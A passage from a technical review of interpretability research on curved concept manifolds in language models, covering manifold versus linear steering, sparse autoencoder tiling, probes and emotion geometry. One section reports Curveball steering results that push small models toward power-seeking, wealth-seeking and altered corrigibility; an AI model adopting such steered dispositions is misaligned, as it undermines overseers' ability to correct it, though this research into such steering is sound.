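| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimised path is closer to the curve in every task. In the task about ages, though, its squared distances from the curve still add up to more than half of its total spread.

The weekday result is the most convincing. The search could adjust 320 numbers (ten vectors with 32 components each) to match 140 (20 targets with seven free probabilities each), so many different paths could have fitted the targets. The path it found still bent towards the curve.

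In the other three tasks, the researchers penalized vectors much longer or shorter than those at the two ends, to keep the search from drifting to a "high-norm shortcut". The shortcut suggests that activations far from the curve can produce similar outputs. The penalty may also have pushed the path outwards from the straight line, which would raise its score. In all four tasks, R² covers only the directions that contain 99% of the curve's variation, so it doesn't measure the path's movement in other directions.

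### Steering on grids and in a video model

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted surfaces with two coordinates to the 5×5 grid of nouns, so they could change one coordinate and hold the other fixed. Using five prompts, they found that the output moved smoothly along a row or column of the grid, with little movement in the other direction. When they followed straight paths instead, the output jumped between the two end positions. The 9×9 cylinder gave similar results. As with weekdays, the fitted surface passes through the positions in between by construction.

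They also steered Llama 3.1 70B around the separate weekday rings for small and large additions. The days stayed in order on the first three rings, and the outputs became less certain as the additions got larger.

For the video model, the researchers moved the encoder's vector between two car positions in 20 steps and decoded each step into an image. Along the curve, the car moves smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, it blurs or appears in an ambiguous place, then jumps to the end position. These images are useful evidence because they come from the network's own decoder, but they show only one pair of positions.

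In the video model, the optimised path in the reverse test stayed very close to the fitted curve. Over 30 pairs of positions, its average distance from the curve was 0.29, compared with 2.22 for the straight path. But the "outputs" in this test are the distributions over positions described earlier, which are computed only from the distances between the encoder's vector and points on the curve. A vector that matches an output on the manifold will therefore almost inevitably be near the curve, whatever the rest of the network does.

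### Three ways to measure the length of a path

Wurgaft and colleagues describe linear steering, manifold steering and the reverse test as shortest paths under three different metrics. A metric G assigns a small step δ at the point h the length

√(δᵀ G(h) δ)

A path's length is the sum of its steps, so changing G changes which path between two points is shortest.

| Metric | Formula | Shortest path |
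|---|---|---|
| Flat | G = I | a straight line |
| Density-based | G = I / (αρ(h) + β) | stays where activations are common |
| Pulled back from outputs | G = JᵀgJ + εI | changes the output as little as possible along the way |

In the flat metric, I is the identity matrix, so a step has its ordinary length everywhere.

In the density-based metric, ρ(h) measures how common natural activations are near h, and α and β are positive constants. Steps through sparse regions count as longer. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, with ρ = 1 on the circle and 0 inside it, and take α = 1 and β = 0.01. A step inside the circle then counts as ten times its ordinary length, while a step along the circle keeps almost the same length. Between opposite points on the circle, the straight path has length 20 under this metric, and the path along the circle has length 3.13.

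This metric gives a reason to prefer the curve, but the experiments used the spline and did not estimate the density. If weekday activations form separate clusters, the gaps between neighbouring days are also sparse. A path around the ring would still be shorter under this metric if several short gaps add up to less distance than one long crossing.

The third metric is a version of the pulled-back metric described earlier. J is again the Jacobian, and g measures the change in the outputs, here using the Hellinger distance. The probabilities of the seven weekdays and the "other" class can vary in only seven dimensions, so most small steps in a space of 4,096 dimensions leave the output almost unchanged. The small constant ε gives those steps some length.

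This metric alone does not lead to the activation curve, because the shortest route from Monday's output to Thursday's goes through mixtures of the two and skips Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by restricting the outputs to the fitted output manifold. In the video model, they varied how strongly the target path had to stay near that manifold. When they removed the restriction, the optimised activations left the activation curve. The match therefore depends on both the fitted output manifold and the distances between outputs.

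### A metric learned without labels

Oozeer and colleagues used their label-free network, which reproduces Hellinger distances between outputs, to define a metric on the activations. To find a path, they started with 50 points on a straight line and moved all except the two endpoints to shorten the path under this metric. They tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of task.

| Task | Energy, straight | Energy, spline | Energy, learned metric | Final target probability, straight or spline | Final target probability, learned metric |
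|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned metric gives the most natural paths for weekdays and months and the least natural for letters and ages. The energies may be on a different scale from those of Wurgaft and colleagues, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

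In this study, the spline has almost no advantage over the straight line. Both methods change only 64 components, and neither changes the model's output much. On the weekday paths, the most likely token is a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the points. This may be because the 1,029 weekday prompts include many paraphrases, so 64 components no longer cover all the variation among the activations, but the study does not establish the cause. The result shows that the spline's advantage depends on details of the intervention.

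Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the learned metric is also unequal, because their method replaces all 4,096 numbers. The final target probability depends only on the last vector, so a straight line in the full space that ended at the same full centroid would do equally well on that measure. In 22 runs on weekdays and months, networks confined to 64 components did about as well as the straight line. Oozeer and colleagues name straight and spline paths in the full space as an important next test.

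They also computed the exact pulled-back metric for weekdays by differentiating through the model's last layers. The resulting paths differed from the learned metric's paths by an average of 0.2% of the distance between their endpoints. This suggests that the network, which takes 30 seconds per pair, is a good substitute for the exact calculation, which takes about three minutes. But both searches started from the same straight line, so their paths would also be similar if neither search moved far from it.

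The weak results for long sequences may come from the preference for direct routes. On the Hellinger scale, the shortest route between two outputs with no overlap has length π/(2√2), or about 1.11. The learned paths for ages have an average length of 1.10 and pass through only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline. They seem to go almost directly between the two ages, which the energy score penalises. Oozeer and colleagues suggest other causes, including insufficient training of the network.

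### Curveball steering on behaviour and tone

All the language tasks so far have one-token answers that name the concept. Wurgaft and colleagues did not test abstract concepts such as refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and note that their geometry may be harder to infer from outputs. These concepts also have no obvious ordered values to fit a curve through.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only two groups of examples, such as power-seeking answers and answers that are not power-seeking. It uses kernel PCA, which in effect adds products of the coordinates, here up to the second or third degree, and then runs PCA. A straight step in this larger space becomes a curved step in activation space, so the change in the activation depends on where it starts. For example, if x² represents a number x, adding 1 to x² moves x from 1 to 1.41, but from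 3 only to 3.16.

At each new token, the method converts the activation into kernel components and adds a fixed step in the direction from one group's average to the other's. It then converts the result back to an activation, which it can do only approximately, and adds back the part of the original activation that the components did not capture.

Raval and colleagues compared this with adding an ordinary difference between averages in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For the first four traits, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer. For the other four, it shows the increase in a language model judge's score out of 100. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept correction.

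| Trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

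Curveball steering does better than linear steering in ten of the sixteen comparisons, worse in five and equally well in one. Linear steering does much better on humour and rudeness in Llama. The scores measure only how strongly a trait appears, not whether the text remains coherent.

The gain is by far the largest for corrigibility in Phi, a model in which linear steering has almost no effect on any of the four behaviours. The linear steps may have been too small for Phi. Both methods multiply a direction by a chosen strength, but the same strength can produce changes of very different sizes, because one direction is in activation space and the other is in kernel space.

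Raval and colleagues also offer direct evidence of curvature. They trained autoencoders, which compress activations and rebuild them, and divided the geodesic distance between pairs of compressed points by the straight-line distance. The ratio was often well above 1. But they measured the geodesic after decoding and the straight line before decoding. A flat decoder that doubled every length would also give a ratio of 2, so variation in the ratio is better evidence of curvature than its size.

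### When linear steering is enough

Linear steering needs only two averages and one addition, so fitting a curve is worthwhile only if it steers noticeably better. To find out when it does, Raval and colleagues placed two groups of artificial points on spheres of different sizes in 512 dimensions. On large spheres, which are nearly flat, linear and Curveball steering performed about equally. On small spheres, linear steering pushed points far from the surface, and larger steps pushed them farther.

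A short path along a strongly curved manifold can also be nearly straight. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line between two points 0.5 apart along the arc stays within about 0.03 of the circle. Neighbouring ages or characters in a line may be close enough that the difference between the straight and curved paths doesn't matter.

If a concept has only two labelled values, such as refusing and complying, an open spline through their centroids is a straight line. Fitting a curve requires intermediate examples or other information about its shape. Wurgaft and colleagues cite earlier work which found that when a concept fits the linear hypothesis, steering raises its log-probability in a simple, predictable way.

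Raval and colleagues suggest a check for choosing between Curveball and linear steering. For each example, they compared the size of the change that Curveball steering makes with the distance to the matching example in the other group. The rank correlation was 0.54 for self-awareness, 0.43 for power-seeking and 0.38 for wealth-seeking, where Curveball steering did better in both models. It was −0.42 for corrigibility, where linear steering did slightly better in Llama, and between −0.01 and 0.15 for the four tones, where the results were mixed. The check does not explain Curveball steering's large gain on corrigibility in Phi. It also still needs testing on new traits, because they proposed it after seeing these results.

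## Finding manifolds with sparse autoencoders and probes

To fit a curve to a concept's activations, a researcher has to know the concept's values and often their order. The researchers who found the clearest manifolds knew both in advance, because they could list the weekdays, count the characters in a line, or choose the mean of the numbers in a prompt. Researchers have no such list for most of what a language model represents, and the activation vectors that encode an unknown concept also encode many other things.

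### Many concepts in one vector

Suppose each activation vector is the sum of a point on a loop for the weekday and a point on another loop for the month. The vectors then fill a two-dimensional surface, and a plot of them may show neither loop. With ten loops, the surface has ten dimensions. Averaging all the vectors for Monday removes the effect of the months if every month is equally common on every weekday, but this requires knowing which vectors belong to Monday.

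Networks can also represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Measuring one feature then picks up traces of others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a method that returns at most one direction per dimension can't find a separate direction for every feature. Sparse autoencoders learn many more directions, but these are only candidates for the network's own features.

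### Nine concepts in Llama 3.1 8B

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) began with concepts they could label. They recorded last-token activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, mostly on prompts that varied one quantity, such as "They are 40 years old." The activations for temperature, age, formality, sentence length and political bias formed roughly one-dimensional shapes. Weekdays formed a circle, years a helix, colours a bowl-shaped surface, and geographical coordinates a branching tree.

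Bhalla and colleagues conclude that manifolds are ubiquitous in language models. Their survey shows that manifolds are easy to find when a researcher chooses an ordered quantity and varies it, but it cannot show how common they are among all the concepts a model represents.

They also steered the model along straight segments between neighbouring centroids, and the probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly. Smooth transitions therefore don't require a spline, though the study did not compare splines with straight segments.

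### How features can divide a manifold

Bhalla and colleagues say that a sparse autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of features can reconstruct every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have no more features than the number of dimensions in the flat subspace containing the manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so its group can have at most two features, whose strengths vary smoothly as the point moves around the circle.

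The alternative is tiling, in which each feature responds to only part of the manifold, as the features for Haiku's character count do. Tiling takes two forms:

- Shattering, in which the features hardly overlap and each detects its own stretch.
- Dilution, in which several redundant features are active at each point and the active set changes gradually along the manifold.

A theorem in the paper gives conditions for capture. The autoencoder must reconstruct the manifold well and have a group of *k* directions that exactly spans the manifold's *k*-dimensional subspace. The cosine similarity between any two of its directions must also be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle. Tiling breaks this last condition. For example, when 24 directions are spread evenly around a circle, neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.97. The theorem also assumes an idealised way of choosing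 the active features, which real autoencoders only approximate.

### Covering a circle with non-negative features

Most sparse autoencoders allow only non-negative strengths, so a circle needs more features than it would if strengths could be negative. On a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, two perpendicular directions, east and north, reach only the quarter between them. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point. Four directions (east, north, west and south) also work, and their strengths are easy to compute. For example, the point (−0.8, 0.6) is 0.8 times west plus 0.6 times north.

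With a constant offset, two features can be enough. If the autoencoder adds (−1, −1) to every reconstruction, the east and north features can reach every point on the circle from there. But the autoencoder would also add the offset on texts unrelated to the circle, where both features would have to be active just to cancel it.

These solutions usually need two active features at once. If only one may be active, the best approximation to a point at an angle φ from the nearest direction has an error of sin φ. With *n* evenly spaced directions, the largest such angle is 180°/n, so keeping every error to ε or less requires

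n ≥ 180° / arcsin(ε)

An error of 0.2 takes 16 directions, 0.1 takes 32, and 0.05 takes 63.

Extra directions can help even when two features can be active at once, because a common training penalty is proportional to the sum of the features' strengths. The closer a point is to a feature's direction, the smaller this sum can be.

| Directions | Largest error with one active feature | Average sum of strengths with two |
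|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 1.01 |

Two active features give an exact reconstruction in every row, so extra directions only reduce the penalty. The number of features on a circle therefore depends on the circle, the error allowed, and the form of sparsity imposed.

### Five kinds of autoencoder

Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 autoencoders of five kinds on the layer 19 activations, using 500 million tokens of text. Each had 32,768 or 65,536 features. For the main analysis, they kept the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

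| Kind | How it limits active features | Number trained | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | penalises the sum of strengths | 5 | 84–96% |
| JumpReLU | removes strengths below a learned threshold | 6 | 84–88% |
| TopK | keeps the *k* largest strengths for each token | 5 | 85–86% |
| BatchTopK | keeps an average of *k* per token across a batch | 4 | 85–88% |
| Matryoshka | like BatchTopK, but with nested groups of features | 5 | 85–89% |

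To test for capture, the researchers picked features one at a time for each manifold, each time taking the one that explained the most remaining variance. Reconstruction kept improving even when the number of features was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime. They averaged this result over manifolds and architectures, so it can't be used to rank the five kinds.

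The comparison is also somewhat strict. Non-negative features may need two directions per dimension, so a group of four features for a circle would be compact in practice. A fairer threshold would be about twice the subspace dimension.

Features from TopK autoencoders split the space around the weekday manifold by angle, while features from standard autoencoders split it along straight boundaries. On the years manifold, most autoencoders had some features that carried information about the decade and others that tracked the last digit and so were active every ten years. This repetition fits the period of 10 in the number helix, and it means a feature's "tile" can consist of many separate pieces of the curve.

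Different autoencoders learned rather different features, but their features gave similar coordinates for positions on the same manifold. This could explain why autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different features, since many sets of features can tile the same curve.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested their account on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space and added four of them together for each data point. Autoencoders with few active features used the same features for unrelated shapes, while those with many spread each shape over redundant features. Autoencoders with an intermediate number of active features captured the shapes best. The 48 shapes together span about 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 128 available, so the test is less crowded than the superposition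 it is meant to imitate, although the randomly placed shapes still interfere with each other.

### Grouping features by when they are active

If a manifold is spread over many features, a researcher has to work out which features belong together. The clustering that revealed the weekday circles grouped features that point in similar directions. But the four directions that cover a circle are perpendicular or opposite, so this method can fail to group them.

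Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by when they are active. They recorded each feature as +1 if active and −1 if not, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

Here *hᵢ* accounts for how often feature *i* is active, and *Jᵢⱼ* measures the direct link between features *i* and *j*. If two features are active together only because both accompany a third, *Jᵢⱼ* is zero. Under capture, the links within a group are mostly positive, because the features are active together. Under shattering, they are mostly negative, because when one feature is active, the others are not. Dilution gives a mixture of positive and negative links, which makes the groups hardest to find.

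In a test on colours, weekdays and temperature, this measure and a simpler one, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, both separated the groups clearly, but similarity of direction did not. The test used only three features per concept, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of other features.

The researchers then ran the method without labels on one BatchTopK autoencoder. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. They do not report results for the other six concepts in their survey. The method also found a group they had not looked for, which seems to track the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They consider the method a workaround until autoencoders can treat a whole manifold as a unit.

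### Whether manifolds use up an autoencoder's features

Tiling could also waste capacity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N autoencoder features, which they call latents, among the features of the network. The total loss is

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where *pᵢ* is how often network feature *i* occurs and *Lᵢ(nᵢ)* is the loss that remains when it has *nᵢ* latents. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, so N latents find the N most common features. A manifold may keep benefiting from more latents, and if it is common enough, giving it another latent reduces the loss more than finding a new, rare feature does.

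Michaud and colleagues assume that *pᵢ* falls as i^−(1+α) and the loss as n^−β. The number of features found then grows in proportion to the number of latents, N, if α < β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) if β < α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

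It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Autoencoders trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions kept improving slowly, with β around 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, as in the four-direction solution for a circle.

One likely reason is that a latent needs a positive threshold to respond to only a narrow arc, and the width of that arc depends on the length of the vector. With a threshold of 0.45, a latent covers about 52 degrees of a circle of radius 0.5 but 154 degrees of a circle of radius 2. The four-direction solution works at any radius with a threshold of zero.

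Michaud and colleagues think this result is probably the strongest argument against the problem, because real features vary in strength. The cone shape of the weekday representation in GPT-2 supports their view, as does the finding that larger dictionaries did not divide Haiku's character count into shorter stretches. But Michaud and colleagues are unsure how ripples like those in Haiku's curve would affect the outcome.

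Their estimates of α do not settle the question. In two autoencoders for Google's Gemma models, the frequency of latents fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They take this to suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), which would make α negative and suggest the harmless case. They also looked for tightly packed latents in a Gemma autoencoder and found few. The near-duplicates they examined were paired with latents that were never active.

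### A probe that chooses its own target

If a researcher can label the concept, superposition is easier to deal with. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, introduces the Manifold Probe, which assumes that an activation vector has the form

x = φ(z) + η

where *z* is the value of the concept, such as a year, φ(z) is the corresponding point on the manifold, and η is the contribution of everything else. The method needs a value of *z* for every input.

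An ordinary linear probe predicts the year itself. The Manifold Probe searches for any smooth function *f* of the year that a weighted sum of the activations can predict, by minimising the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

The function must have an average of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise *f* = 0 would give a perfect score. The probe then looks for another function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For example, if the weekdays formed a circle, it would find a cosine and a sine. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function to find the direction that encodes it, and adds up the directions to get the manifold.

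This works under superposition because the other contributions average out, provided they are independent of *z*. Modell's data on time combine songs, films and books, so if the mix changes from year to year, part of the difference between songs and books could end up in the manifold for time.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the names of 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. The probe is so flexible that it can easily overfit. Half of the places give about 8,700 training examples, and an unpenalised regression on 4,096 activations would explain nearly half the variance even in a random target. Modell therefore penalised large weights and functions that bend sharply, and used the training data to choose the size of both penalties. Modell then scored each function on the other half of the data and stopped counting functions at the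 point where the scores fell below zero and stayed there.

In the middle of the network, the best-predicted function of time was close to the year itself. The evidence for the next functions is that the probe could predict them on new works. Their curved plot is not evidence in itself, because they must bend to be uncorrelated with the first. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, five functions roughly separated the decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44. For places, many of the 32 rotated functions picked out individual states.

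Modell also steered the model's answers about release dates. Adding the manifold's vector for a target year at the end of a title made years near the target more likely. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, and there was no effect from about layer 20 onward. This is evidence that the model uses these directions, but weak evidence that the curve matters. Modell multiplied each vector by 100, which takes the activations far from the manifold, and did not compare the result with steering along a straight line.

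### Emotions in short stories

Emotions have no agreed order, so they are a harder case than years. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied emotions in Llama 3.1 8B using short synthetic stories. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In separate runs with only the story as input, they recorded the activations at the end of each sentence.

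They used UMAP to draw separate two-dimensional maps of the ratings and the activations. Distances between the six emotions' centroids in the ratings map had a correlation of 0.92 with those in the activations map, and 0.93 with distances based on human judgements of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post about the same work, describes emotions as lying along a curved structure in the model's activations.

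The UMAP picture supports only part of this description. UMAP is designed to keep close neighbours together and is less reliable for the long distances between groups, and these correlations depend on those distances. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted the maps to the sentences with the highest ratings for each emotion. That selection favours separate groups and leaves out many of the mixed cases that would show whether a continuous surface connects them.

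Six emotions give only 15 distances, and one broad division can account for most of the agreement between the two maps. Both maps separate happiness and surprise from the four negative emotions. Suppose distances average 1 within these groups and 3 between them, and all other variation is unrelated in the two maps, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected correlation is then about 0.92. A control set of six loosely related concepts, including animals and magic, still gave a correlation of 0.71. The activations also encode how far the story has progressed, so movement across the map may not reflect emotion alone.

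The picture is therefore good evidence that the model separates positive from negative emotions, but weak evidence for a curved surface or for exact distances. Other results in the study do not depend on UMAP. Linear probes predicted the ratings from the activations with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Measuring the distances between centroids in the full activation space would show how much of the agreement remains without the maps.

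### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Spline through centroids | a label for every input, and whether the curve closes | a smooth curve |
| Grouping autoencoder features | a trained autoencoder and a large sample of text | groups of features without names |
| Manifold Probe | a value for every input, and the kind of space (such as a line or a plane) | a curve or surface, and a test score for each function |
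| UMAP of emotion ratings | a list of emotions and a question about each | a two-dimensional picture |

Grouping features is the only one of these methods that can find a concept nobody thought to look for, but a person still has to interpret each group and decide which are real. The metric for label-free steering falls between these methods in how much people must specify in advance, since it needs only a list of possible answers.

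A researcher could also combine the methods by using a group of features to identify a candidate quantity, such as measurement error, then labeling that quantity in new texts and testing it with the Manifold Probe. Temperature would be a good test case because grouping has already found features for it and its values are easy to label. So far Modell has tried the probe only on dates and places, and in a different Llama model, so it is unknown whether the two methods would recover the same curve from the same activations.
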